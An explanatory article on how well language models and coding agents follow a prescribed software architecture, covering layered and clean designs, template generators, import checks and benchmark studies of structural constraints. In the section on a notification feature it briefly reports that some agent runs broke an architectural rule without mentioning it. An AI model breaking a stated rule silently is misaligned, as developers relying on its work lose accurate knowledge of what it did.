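# How far language models follow a software architecture when they generate code, and where they fail at system design

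## What does it mean for generated code to follow an architecture?

Code generation means using a program to write source code. Older generators fill fixed templates with values from a formal design, so a developer can predict from the templates which files will appear and how they will fit together. Since the early 2020s, developers have also used large language models, which write code from a description in ordinary language. Their output is far more varied and includes things no template could supply, but nothing in how they work guarantees where the code goes or what it connects to.

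Where code goes matters because most software has an *architecture*, which divides the system into parts, gives each part a responsibility and limits which parts may depend on which. A *repository* is the versioned collection of files that makes up a project. The most visible way for one file to depend on another is to *import* it, using a line near the top that makes the other file's code available. A *dependency rule* specifies which imports, of other parts or of outside libraries, the architecture permits or forbids. Code *conforms* when it agrees with the architecture its developers prescribed, and each breach is a *violation*. A program with many violations can still run correctly, but a later change to one part, such as replacing the database, can break another, such as the web pages.

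### A small web service

Suppose a shop runs a web service through which customers look up their orders. Its developers wrote it in Python and laid it out like this:

```
openapi.yaml            the API specification
shop/
  routes/orders.py      receives web requests, sends responses
  services/orders.py    applies the shop's rules
  data/orders.py        reads and writes the database
  entities/order.py     defines what an order is
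```

Each directory under `shop/` is a layer. When a request for order 17 arrives, a function in `routes` reads the order number from the web address and calls a function in `services`. The service function applies the shop's rules, such as the rule that customers may view only their own orders. To get the order, it calls the data-access layer, `data`, which queries the database through SQLAlchemy. SQLAlchemy is an *ORM* (object-relational mapper), a library that lets code read and write database rows as objects, so a row of the orders table becomes an object with fields. The data layer copies those fields into an `Order`, a plain object with no connection to the database, and returns it to the service function.

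The developers allow these imports and no others between the layers:

| Files in | May import |
|---|---|
| `routes` | `services`, `entities` |
| `services` | `data`, `entities` |
| `data` | `entities`, SQLAlchemy |
| `entities` | none of the other layers |

Routes may not import `data`, even though it is lower in the same stack. A route that fetched orders directly from the data layer would skip the ownership rule in `services` and show customers each other's orders.

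The remaining file, `openapi.yaml`, is the *API specification*. It lists the routes, inputs, outputs and status codes of the service's application programming interface (API) in a machine-readable format, usually OpenAPI. According to the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.1.1*, such a description covers the surface of an API, and other tools can generate documentation, clients and servers from it. The specification contains nothing about layers, so a service can match it exactly while breaking every rule in the table above, and following those rules doesn't guarantee the right status codes.

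### Layered, clean and hexagonal architecture

The shop has a *layered* architecture, in which imports run from top to bottom. The documentation for ArchUnit, a Java library for testing architecture, gives a typical example in which a user interface sits above business logic, which sits above persistence (the code that stores data). The interface may not access persistence directly.

This kind of layering makes the business rules depend on the database code, because `services` imports `data`. *Clean architecture*, which Robert C. Martin described in *The Clean Architecture* (Clean Coder Blog, 2012), removes that dependency. It arranges code in concentric circles, with entities at the centre, then use cases (roughly the shop's services), then adapters that convert data between formats, and finally the frameworks, the database and the web on the outside. The number of circles can vary, but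 source code dependencies must always follow what Martin calls the Dependency Rule, which says they "can only point inwards". Code in an inner circle may not even mention a name declared in an outer circle.

A service still has to get orders out of a database, so its calls must go outwards to the data layer while imports point inwards. An interface, which lists functions without their contents, makes this possible. The developers would write an interface `OrderStore` inside `services`, with one function, `find_order`. The data layer would import that interface and implement it in a class that uses SQLAlchemy. A short start-up file creates an object of that class and passes it to the service. The service calls `find_order` on whatever object it receives, so `services/orders.py` does not import `data`. Martin adds that simple data structures may cross the boundary but a row in the database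 library's own format may not, because the inner code would then depend on the library.

*Hexagonal architecture*, which Alistair Cockburn described in 2005, uses the same inversion. Its interfaces are called "ports" and the classes behind them "adapters". arc42's *Hexagonal Architecture* explains that it differs from layering because the core of the program owns the interfaces and the data layer has to fit them. It also describes the "onion" architecture of 2008 as a related design with the same rule that dependencies point inward.

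These differences determine what counts as a violation. In the layered shop, `services/orders.py` may import `data`, but `data/orders.py` may not import `services`. In a clean one, these rules are reversed. So no one can judge from the code alone whether it conforms. Someone must first prescribe the rules, which an instruction to "use a good architecture" does not do.

### Generating code from a template

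The shop's developers could generate their route files. They would need a *design model*, a formal description of the system from which code can follow. Class diagrams and database schemas serve this purpose in many projects; here the API specification would do. This is its entry for looking up an order, cut down from the pattern in Swagger's *Paths and Operations*:

```yaml
paths:
  /orders/{order_id}:
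    get:
      tags: [orders]
      operationId: get_order
      parameters:
        - name: order_id
          in: path
          required: true
          schema:
            type: integer
      responses:
        "200":
          description: The order
        "404":
          description: No such order
```

A *template-based generator* produces code by filling fixed text patterns with values from the design model. OpenAPI Generator is an open-source program of this type. As OpenAPI Generator's *Using Templates* explains, it first reads the specification into a data structure that holds the operations with their names, parameters and types, and then applies that structure to templates in a notation called Mustache, where double braces mark the gaps. A much simplified template for the shop's routes might read:

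```
from fastapi import APIRouter
from shop.services import {{tag}} as service

router = APIRouter()
{{#operations}}{{#operation}}
@router.{{method}}("{{path}}")
def {{operationId}}({{#allParams}}{{paramName}}: {{dataType}}{{/allParams}}):
    return service.{{operationId}}({{#allParams}}{{paramName}}{{/allParams}})
{{/operation}}{{/operations}}
```

FastAPI is a Python library for web services. The tags `{{#operations}}{{#operation}}` open a loop, and the generator repeats the lines inside it once for every operation. In place of `{{operationId}}` it puts the operation's name. It has already translated OpenAPI's `integer` into Python's `int`. The result is this file:

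```python
# shop/routes/orders.py
from fastapi import APIRouter
from shop.services import orders as service

router = APIRouter()

@router.get("/orders/{order_id}")
def get_order(order_id: int):
    return service.get_order(order_id)
```

Fixed rules also determine the file's location. OpenAPI Generator's *Customization* describes how the program groups operations by tag and writes one file per tag, with settings for the package and the filename's ending. In the manual's example, the tag `Equipment` produces `EquipmentInterface.kt`. With suitable settings, the shop's tag `orders` produces `shop/routes/orders.py` on every run.

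The structure is certain because the words `from shop.services import` are constant text in the template, and no ordinary value in the specification can change them into an import of `shop.data`. If the specification grows to 400 operations, all 400 functions will call the service layer. A developer can check whether the generated routes respect the import table by reading nine lines of template once.

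A template reproduces mistakes just as reliably. The template above puts no comma between parameters, so for every operation with two parameters it would write `customer_id: intorder_id: int`, which Python cannot parse. OpenAPI Generator's own Java template has an extra tag for the comma. Unusual input values can also cause errors. The manual gives the example of a schema with three properties named `_type`, `type` and `type_`, which collide in the generated Java client until the developer maps them to other names by hand.

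A template covers only what the design model expresses. The OpenAPI entry doesn't record that customers may view only their own orders, so no template can derive that check from it, and a programmer has to write `services/orders.py`. Developers could extend the design model with notations for ownership rules, discounts and refunds, but with enough of these additions the model would become a programming language, and they would still be writing the rules as code.

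Hand edits are another difficulty. If someone adds a line to the generated `shop/routes/orders.py`, the next run overwrites it. OpenAPI Generator can skip files listed in an ignore file, but those files then no longer reflect changes in the specification. Teams can also keep generated and handwritten code separate, for example by generating an interface and writing the class that implements it by hand.

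Somebody also has to maintain the generator itself. OpenAPI Generator's manual estimates that editing existing templates is enough in perhaps 90% of cases. Even adding a log message to each call in a Java client, the manual's worked example, requires the developer to copy the whole directory of Java templates and edit four of them, one only because the default client relies on an outdated build tool. The team then has to maintain that copy. For a structure that no existing generator supports, the team has to write and compile its own generator, including both the templates and the code that prepares the data for them.

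Programmers have long wanted to escape this kind of work. In the 1940s "automatic programming" meant automating the punching of paper tape, and later it meant compilers, which translate languages such as Fortran into machine code. The computer scientist David Parnas concluded in 1985 that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. In 2001 the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, launched *model-driven architecture*. Developers would describe a system in platform-independent diagrams, and tools would turn these into platform-specific designs and then into code. Acceleo, a template-based generator first released in 2006 that later joined the Eclipse Foundation, implements the group's standard for the last step, from design model to text. It can also regenerate a file without losing hand edits. Model-driven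 architecture never became the normal way to write software. The research firm Forrester pronounced it dead on arrival in 2006, and critics objected that it only went from diagram to code, while real projects also change the code.

### What changes with a language model

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. Developers who want a new route for the shop would put the OpenAPI entry, the import table and perhaps some existing files into the model's input, followed by the request. Including the architecture in the input makes conforming code more likely, often far more likely, but unlike the constant line in a template, it does not make other code impossible.

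A model can follow the architecture in nearly every file and still have a low chance of getting a whole project right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes the correct import in a route file 97% of the time, and that the shop needs 40 route files. If the slips were independent, the chance of 40 correct files would be 0.97 to the power of 40, or about 30%. Real slips are not independent, because a model tends to continue patterns already in its input. One wrong file can lead to several more, and a good example can prevent them.

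In return the model can write the part that templates leave empty. Given the sentence "customers may view only their own orders", it can write the check, and it needs no special notation to do so. (Some systems let templates fix the structure and a language model write the rest.)

Most developers now use language models through *coding agents*. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies these tools, along with instructions, checks and feedback. At the start of a session, the agent usually loads a *context file*, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, where the team writes down its conventions. To add a route for customers, an agent can list the directories, open `shop/routes/orders.py`, follow the same structure, run the tests and fix what fails. A model that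 answers a single prompt has only what the developer pasted in. An agent can look up more, but it may not open the relevant file, and it still generates each line by sampling.

### How a structural check works

Nothing guarantees beforehand that a language model's code will follow the architecture, so developers have to check the code afterwards. A *behavioural test* checks what the program does, regardless of how it is organised. For the shop, it might request order 17 and compare the reply with the correct one. A route that reads the database directly can pass this test because it returns the same reply. To find the shortcut, developers need a *structural check*, which automatically tests how the code is organised, for example what it imports or where its files are.

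An import check for the shop takes three steps. It assigns each file to a layer by its directory. It then reads the import lines, which it can do without running the program. Finally it turns each import into a pair of layers and looks the pair up in the table of allowed imports. Take one line from each of two files:

```python
# in shop/services/orders.py
from shop.data.orders import find_order

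# in shop/routes/orders.py
from shop.data.orders import find_order
```

The line in the service file gives the pair (`services`, `data`), which is in the table, so it passes. The same line in the route file gives (`routes`, `data`), which is not in the table, so the check reports a violation with the file and line number. ArchUnit does much the same for Java, but it reads compiled code, so it also finds calls between classes.

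A ready-made tool for Python reduces the work to a few lines of configuration. In the format of Import Linter's *Layers*, the shop's stack would be:

```
[importlinter]
root_package = shop

[importlinter:contract:shop-layers]
name = Shop layers
type = layers
layers =
    shop.routes
    shop.services
    shop.data
    shop.entities
```

With this file in place, Import Linter fails whenever a lower layer imports a higher one, even indirectly, as when `data` imports a helper file that imports `services`. But the configuration is less strict than the shop's own table. It lets a higher layer import any lower one, so the illegal import in the route file would pass. To catch it, the developers must add another rule, such as Import Linter's "protected" type, which lets only listed modules import a given part directly. If a language model puts database code in `shop/helpers/`, the layer rule also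 lets the routes import it, because that directory belongs to no layer. An optional "exhaustive" setting makes the check fail on any module that the developers have not declared. A passing check therefore covers only the rules somebody wrote down, which may be fewer than the rules the team has in mind.

Harnesses can run such a check and return the violations to the agent for repair. Researchers also use these checks to score models, often with *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt satisfies every requirement of a task. For example, a model might make ten attempts at the shop, of which seven pass the behavioural tests, six pass the structural checks and four pass both. Its estimated pass@1 is 70% if the task requires only correct behaviour and 40% if it also requires following the architecture.

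Some violations leave no import behind. Here is the illegal route again, rewritten:

```python
# shop/routes/orders.py
def get_order(order_id: int, store):
    return store.find_order(order_id)
```

At start-up, another file passes in an object from the data layer as `store`. The route still reads orders directly and skips the ownership rule, but it passes the check because it doesn't import `shop.data`. Banning this technique wouldn't work, because clean architecture also connects a service to its database by handing over an object at run time. A similar leak occurs when the data layer returns a SQLAlchemy row object instead of a plain `Order`. The service then works with a database object without importing the database library.

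Gaps like these are common in practice. *Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (2016) reports on trials of static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In one company's system, the components connected only at run time, so the tool found no dependencies between them and the researchers could not apply the architecture check. Two other systems had no written architecture to check against.

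Tools that check whether code follows an architecture can miss even ordinary dependencies. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) compared ten such tools on Java code written for the test, which contained 34 types of dependency. On average, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies in this code and 72% of those within a module of FreeMind, an open-source program.

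Dependencies are even harder to detect in Python, because programmers need not declare what type of object a function receives. *Evaluating the Impact of Possible Dependencies on Architecture-level Maintainability* (Jin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) compares the same small design written in Java and Python. A commercial analysis tool found 26 dependencies between files in the Java version but only 9 in the Python version, which made the Python code look better organised than it was. Across 499 open-source Python projects, files involved in such hidden dependencies took on average 30% more maintenance effort than files involved in visible ones.

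Some tools try to recover information that the source code leaves out. *ArchPython* (2020) presents a conformance checker that infers the likely types of Python variables before it compares the code with the planned architecture. The checker also reports dependencies that the plan calls for but the code lacks. *Detecting Architectural Erosion using Runtime Verification* (2019) proposes monitoring the program while it runs. This would catch the route that calls `store.find_order`, but only if a test or user requests an order during monitoring.

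## Do models implement the specification they are given, and does its format matter?

An API specification is the easiest part of an architecture to test, because a program can send requests to the finished service and compare the replies with the document. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) did this for 28 small backends, the server side of web applications. Each has about two endpoints (an endpoint is one route with one method, such as reading an order or deleting it). Models had to write each whole backend at once in each of 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The researchers also tested three models with both an OpenAPI specification and a plain-text description of the same backend. Pass@1 was higher with OpenAPI, by 7.9 points for o3-mini, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 5.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

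Some of that gain may come from extra detail. The OpenAPI documents averaged 420 tokens, compared with 280 for the plain texts, and OpenAPI has set places for status codes and field types, which plain text can leave vague. The tasks have also become easy for models since February 2025. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports an October 2026 run in which code for 26 of the 28 backends passed the functional tests in FastAPI with the ordinary prompt, although only 17 also withstood every attack.

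Passing these tests doesn't show where the files are, but Chauhan, Rasheed and colleagues (2025), in *From Specification to Service*, checked folders as well as endpoints. In their GPT-4o-based system, one agent writes the OpenAPI specification, another turns it into a JavaScript server, and others start the server, read its logs and repair it. They gave it seven specifications of public APIs, none longer than 300 lines, with 34 paths in total. They checked the generated code by hand and found every specified path and method. Five of the seven servers started at the first attempt, and the system repaired the other two when asked.

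All seven projects lacked the same two directories that the prompt explicitly requested, `src/models` and `src/middlewares`, so the cause was probably systematic, such as GPT-4o's usual way of laying out a small server. The two failed starts came mainly from faults in the database schema, such as invalid model definitions, so some of the code that belonged in `src/models` probably existed elsewhere.

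An endpoint can also exist but do the wrong thing. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on 56 larger services with 2,345 operations in total, about 42 each. It adapted real open-source applications, rewriting their interfaces and rules so that a model could not simply reproduce the original code. A coding agent received an OpenAPI file and a text covering what schemas express badly, such as roles, ownership and side effects. It had to deliver a Python service that passed all the hidden tests.

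On the first version of the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded with 58.9% of the services and GPT-5.5 with 55.4%. The researchers then added 640 tests to the original 7,250, after checking each one against the specification to avoid hidden requirements. GPT-5.5 fell to 28.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 to 17.9%, and no other model completed more than three services. None of the added tests checked whether an endpoint existed. The largest group, 191 tests, covered authorization. In the shop, a service would fail such a test if it returned order 17 to the wrong customer. Another 144 tests covered input validation.

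The scoring is strict because rare errors add up, as they did across the shop's 40 route files. With about 141 tests per service, a service with an independent 99% chance of passing each test would have a 24% chance of passing them all. So these services may get almost everything right. Their structure is unknown because Guo and colleagues let the agent choose the framework, storage and internal design, and did not examine the source code.

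A clear specification is not enough to prevent such errors. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent explores a finished program without access to its source code and writes a specification. A second agent rebuilds the program from that document. The researchers examined 50 failed tests by hand, from four models including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. In 52% of them, the specification was correct and complete, but the code did not follow it. One common fault was that the rebuilt program listed a command in its help text but rejected it when run. Vague descriptions, such as an error without its exit code, caused another 26% of the failures, and omissions or mistakes in the specification caused 14%.

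### One architecture in five formats

These experiments left the internal structure to the model. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, prescribed it, and varied only how the specification expressed it. The system is a small task-management service in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. It has seven components: a router that receives web requests, five services (for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications) and an event bus. Through the bus, one service can announce that something has happened and others can react, without either side knowing about the other. The specification lists 25 routes, a directory layout, the reasons for three design decisions, and six hard rules:

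- No service calls another directly.
- Each service alone reads and writes its own data.
- Only the router handles HTTP.
- A task's status moves only forwards, from "todo" to "in-progress" to "done".
- The program uses no external packages.
- Each service has its own file.

Canedo wrote this specification in five formats. One was ordinary prose. Another combined Mermaid diagrams, which are written as text, with numbered rules and decision records, and a third added a full OpenAPI specification to these. The fourth used C4, a notation that breaks a system down level by level, and the fifth used TypeScript interfaces with import rules in the style of ArchUnit. Six models received each version three times, for 90 runs in all. The models worked as agents that could read and write files and run commands for up to 50 turns.

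Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as judge. Without knowing which format an agent had received, it gave marks from 1 to 10 for adherence to the architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the rules. A separate program checked routes, imports and files. Canedo published these averages in August 2026:

| Model | Lowest judge score | Highest judge score | Spread | Routes built from prose | Routes built from TypeScript interfaces |
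|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.33 (C4) | 8.50 (Mermaid) | 0.17 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 (prose) | 6.92 (Mermaid) | 0.83 | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 6.58 (OpenAPI) | 7.50 (TypeScript) | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 (prose) | 6.83 (C4) | 1.08 | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 (prose) | 7.25 (OpenAPI) | 1.67 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.50 (TypeScript) | 6.92 (OpenAPI) | 2.42 | 100% | 100% |

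Canedo concludes that format hardly matters for the strongest models but matters a good deal for weaker ones, which do better with formats close to code. Sonnet 4.6 used the fewest tokens with prose, averaging 433,000 per run compared with 1,060,000 for Mermaid, and scored almost the same with both.

The evidence for the weaker models looks stronger in the table than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest spread because it scored 4.50 with TypeScript interfaces, the format that is supposed to help, and 5.83 with prose. Without the TypeScript result, its spread would be 1.09.

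Scores also varied widely between identical runs. Sonnet 4.6 received 9.50, 8.75 and 7.25 for three runs from the same Mermaid specification. With that much variation, the best and worst of five three-run averages would typically differ by about one point even if format made no difference. The gaps between the best and worst formats for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are about that size. The Haiku 4.5 results support Canedo's conclusion better, since all three OpenAPI runs (6.50 to 8.00) scored higher than all three prose runs (5.25 to 6.25). But OpenAPI was the best of four alternatives to prose, and singling it out after seeing the scores tends to overstate its advantage. Canedo reports no significance tests and calls the result exploratory.

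The most striking result is the rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash's route coverage from 33% with prose to 100% with TypeScript interfaces. Coverage was also 33% with Mermaid and OpenAPI, and it was 67% with C4. Three all-or-nothing runs would produce these thirds, so each run probably gave either a complete router or none that the checker could recognise. If so, the model wrote a complete router in all three TypeScript runs and in five of the twelve runs with other formats. If format made no difference, all three TypeScript runs would succeed by chance about one time in eight. Canedo argues that the improvement needs no statistical test because the checker counts every route, but it counts them in only three programs per format.

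Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran the demonstration program that would have exposed a missing router, and it stopped after 12.5 turns on average. Sonnet 4.6 ran the program every time, and GPT-5 did in 53% of its runs.

### Folders

The specification put the router in `src/router.ts`, the event bus in `src/event-bus.ts` and the services under `src/services/`. Canedo reports, without giving counts, that Sonnet 4.6 followed this layout more consistently when the specification was in one of the four structured formats than when it was in prose. With prose, the model sometimes put the services in their own directory and sometimes left all the files at one level.

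File structure makes up a tenth of the automatic checker's compliance score. Sonnet's prose runs still scored 100%, so the checker evidently accepted flat layouts too. All six models scored 100% with TypeScript interfaces, but that is therefore weak evidence about their folder structure. The result is still better than GPT-4o's seven projects without a `src/models` directory, though the models, prompts and checks all differed.

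### A feature that the rules make awkward

Suppose Mia is responsible for task 17 and a colleague comments on it. The notification service should notify Mia when it receives the `comment.added` event, which the comment service publishes. But the comment service has only the task's number. The task service stores who is responsible for the task, and the rules forbid the comment service from calling the task service or reading its data.

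Every format led to trouble at this point. Sonnet's best runs from the Mermaid specification solved the problem in the router, which may call any service. In simplified form:

```ts
// src/router.ts
const task = taskService.get(taskId);
commentService.add(taskId, text, task.assigneeId);

// src/services/comment-service.ts, inside add()
eventBus.publish("comment.added", { taskId, text, assigneeId });
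```

The router looks up Mia and passes her identifier along with the comment, so neither service depends on the other. But the router then contains application logic, and any other code that adds a comment must repeat the lookup. The developers could also have the notification service listen for `task.assigned` events and keep its own list of who is responsible for each task. That also follows all six rules, but the list is a second copy of the data and becomes outdated if a task is reassigned without an event.

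When the specification was written in prose, the results were less consistent. In some runs the model intercepted the event, in some it had the router republish the event with the missing information, and in some it broke the rule without mentioning that it had.

Canedo's six rules don't settle which of these solutions are acceptable. They allow only the router to handle HTTP, but don't specify whether the router may do anything else. The judge gave high marks to some runs in which the router did the lookup, but in other runs it counted coordination between services through the router as a violation. A human reviewer could be just as unsure. A team that wants consistent code would have to decide in advance what else the router may do and write it down, because otherwise an agent will make that choice itself during the run.

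### What happens without the architecture

Canedo also gave Sonnet 4.6 the features, routes and data fields without any architectural guidance, and ran it three times. Every run included all 25 routes, and the demonstration worked. The model never built an event bus. Instead, it wrote request handlers around a shared data store, which is a common way to build a small service. The judge's average score fell from 8.42 for the prose specification to 5.08, with adherence to the architecture falling from 7.67 to 3.00 and compliance with the rules from 8.00 to 3.00.

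Much of that fall comes from the design of the comparison, because the judge marked these programs against rules the model had never seen. The low marks show only that Sonnet 4.6 does not produce this particular architecture unprompted. The programs were not necessarily bad, although the mark for code quality also fell, from 9.00 to 7.33.

Better behavioural tests would not have produced the event bus either. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, prove a limit on what tests of a program's output can achieve. If "acceptable" means a program with both the right behaviour and the right structure, then

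P(acceptable, given that it passes the tests) ≤ P(acceptable) / P(right behaviour)

however many tests there are. Suppose a model writes a correctly behaving service 80% of the time, and one that also uses an event bus 8% of the time. Tests can weed out the services that misbehave. Among the rest at most one in ten has an event bus, and no further test of outputs can improve on that, because the other nine return the same replies. The proof treats tests as a filter on finished programs. A test in the prompt might also change what the model writes, but nothing ensures that it changes the structure in the desired direction.

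The automatic compliance score for the three programs without an event bus was 96.8%, just below the 100% for prose. The existence of components, communication patterns, behavioural rules and routes are worth 20 points each, and data ownership and file structure are worth 10 each. A program with no event bus and a shared data store should lose most of the 30 points for communication and data ownership, but these programs lost only 3.2 points. The checker found eight of the nine components it looks for, which explains 2.2 of those points if components count equally.

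Almost all the remaining checks must therefore have passed. They probably test for forbidden things, mainly imports from one service file into another, which handlers that share a data store don't need. The score mostly measures whether certain named parts exist and certain imports are absent, and it hardly depends on whether the parts communicate as prescribed. A checker that also reports planned dependencies missing from the code, as ArchPython does for Python, would have detected that nothing used an event bus.

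### When the judge and the checker disagree

Because the checker is so lenient, the evaluation depends heavily on the judge, but their scores seldom agree. Across the 90 runs, the correlation between the judge's mark for rule compliance and the automatic compliance score was 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was 0.15 for adherence to the architecture and 0.63 between the judge's mark for completeness and route coverage.

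In 11 of the 90 runs, the checker found no violation but the judge gave 5 or less for compliance. Some of these programs passed one service to another as an object at start-up, like the shop's rewritten route. The judge also missed violations that the checker caught, and gave one program 10 out of 10 for compliance although one of its services imported another. The two disagreed widely on the runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro from TypeScript interfaces, which scored 100% for compliance from the checker and 4.50 from the judge.

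Canedo had GPT-5 judge 30 of the programs again. The two judges' overall marks had a correlation of 0.47. They agreed least about rule compliance, where the correlation was 0.37 and GPT-5's marks were 1.27 points higher on average. Canedo finds no sign that either model favours its own family, since GPT-5 gave every family higher marks than Sonnet did. But the gap was 1.00 points for OpenAI's code and 1.08 for Google's, and only 0.67 for Anthropic's. A mild preference by Sonnet for Anthropic's code would produce this pattern, but with eight to ten programs per family, it could also be chance.

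No human graded the code, so we can't tell which measure is closer to an experienced developer's judgment. On both measures, Sonnet 4.6 built nearly everything in the specification, whichever of the five formats it was given. For the other models, the ranking of formats depends on the measure used.

### Notation or content?

The five specifications differ in more than notation, although Canedo calls them informationally equivalent. The prose version includes the instruction that services should use the event bus instead of calling each other. The TypeScript version also gives the name, inputs and result of every service method, and specifies which files the import rule covers. An agent that writes TypeScript can copy those interfaces into its program. The OpenAPI version contains the Mermaid diagrams and the numbered rules, plus schemas and status codes. One person wrote all five versions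 for one small system. The models were not new, since Guo and colleagues had tested Gemini 3.5 Flash a month before Canedo published results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When researchers change the notation and little else, the effect is small. In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026), one model received the same quality requirements, for example on performance and readability, as JSON or as prose, and the difference in pass@1 was negligible. In *SpecFirst*, GPT-5.4-mini rebuilt 50 command-line programs from specifications in three styles. The rebuilt programs passed 60.7% of the tests when the agent writing the specification chose its own form, 61.7% with a formal template of requirements and scenarios, and 62.6% with fixed headings. With no specification they passed 55.9%, so having a specification mattered more than its style.

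Larger effects appear when the specification fixes more of the program. Golatkar and colleagues took existing programs and derived several kinds of specification from each. Agents then had to rebuild the programs without seeing the originals. Some specifications described only behaviour, some were prose design documents, and some were "skeletons", which contain the program's modules and functions with the bodies left out. For the shop, part of a skeleton might be:

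```python
# shop/services/orders.py
def get_order(order_id: int, customer_id: int) -> Order:
    """Return the order with this number.

    Raises NotFound if it belongs to another customer.
    """
```

The study, published in October 2026, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM 5.2. Structural specifications raised the average share of tests passed from 71.7% to 89.2% on one set of programs and from 29.0% to 74.2% on another. Specifications of behaviour alone added at most 9.4 points. Skeletons did better than prose design documents. Longer design documents helped, but even at four to seven times the input they did not match the best skeletons.

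Small models gained most, as in Canedo's experiment. Luna rose from 67% to 90% on the first set and from 21.1% to 79.5% on the second, coming within about 5 to 8 points of Sol's best results at roughly a fifteenth and a twenty-sixth of the cost. This is stronger evidence for code-like specifications than three runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it does not isolate the effect of format either. Each skeleton came from a finished, working program and therefore contained design decisions that the task description lacked. In practice, a developer would have to make those decisions before writing the skeleton. The main scores also count passed tests, so they don't measure how faithfully the agents kept to the modules and functions they were given.

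Adding detail to a specification can make results worse, even when the detail is correct. When Golatkar and colleagues added further correct but very detailed contracts to their best skeletons, the agents passed fewer tests, and the drop was largest for the smaller models. Dente and colleagues added architectural requirements one after another to a fixed OpenAPI specification and found that these can do much more damage.

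## What happens when layers, a database and an ORM are required together?

Production services usually have to meet several structural requirements at once. The shop must keep its four layers separate, store its orders in a particular database and access that database through SQLAlchemy. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured how adding such requirements affects the code that coding agents write. They posted the study in May and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in October.

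Every task uses the same API. It is called Conduit, comes from a public project named RealWorld and describes a small blogging platform where users publish articles, comment, mark favourites and follow each other. Its OpenAPI specification takes about 500 lines to define 19 endpoints. Starting from an empty directory, the agent had to build the server in one of eight web frameworks: Flask, FastAPI, Django and aiohttp for Python, or Express, Koa, Fastify and Hono for JavaScript. The prompt could then add up to three requirements:

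- **Layers.** The code has routes, services, data access and entities, each in its own directory. Each layer may depend only on the layer below it, and only services may use data access.
- **A database.** This is either SQLite, which keeps everything in one file, or PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server.
- **An ORM.** This is SQLAlchemy in Python and Sequelize in JavaScript.

An ORM needs a database, so there are ten valid combinations, and eight frameworks make 80 tasks. The agents attempted each task three times.

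The researchers tested every finished server with the same 32 requests, sent in a fixed order. They checked the replies against 291 assertions, each a single check, such as that the status code is 201 or that an article's `favorited` field changes to true after a user marks it. The agents had no access to these tests while they worked. The researchers then used three structural checks, which they call verifiers, to determine whether the code had the required layers, database and ORM. A run that failed any of the three scored zero, however many assertions it had passed.

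### The same tests at every level

Each model used the very small Mini-SWE-Agent harness, the larger OpenHands harness, or both. The table gives the average percentage of assertions passed. The researchers tested the models marked with an asterisk on only 16 of the 80 tasks to save money.

| Model | Harness | No requirements | One | Two | All three | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
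| MiniMax-M2.5* | OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 | 17.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5* | Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 | 40.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2* | Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 | 45.4 |
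| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mini-SWE-Agent | 29.6 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | OpenHands | 26.2 | 17.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 25.4 |

The first eight rows are the combinations that passed more than half the assertions without structural requirements. Their average pass rate fell from 78.1% to 48.5%, which Dente and colleagues round to 30 points. The abstract of the conference version gives the same figure. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite the study for a fall of 27 points. The average fall across all eleven combinations in the preprint, including the weakest, Devstral-Small, is 26.6 points, so they may have used that figure.

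A good score without requirements did not guarantee a good score with them. Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent scored 21 points higher than GPT-5-mini in OpenHands when there were no requirements, but 6 points lower when all of them applied.

### The price of each requirement

Dente and colleagues measured the effect of each requirement by comparing pairs of tasks that differ only in that requirement. On average, requiring PostgreSQL lowered the share of assertions passed by 19.3 points, requiring SQLite by 14.3, and requiring the layers by 9.1. Requiring an ORM lowered it by 1.5 points for SQLAlchemy and 0.6 for Sequelize, both within the margin of error.

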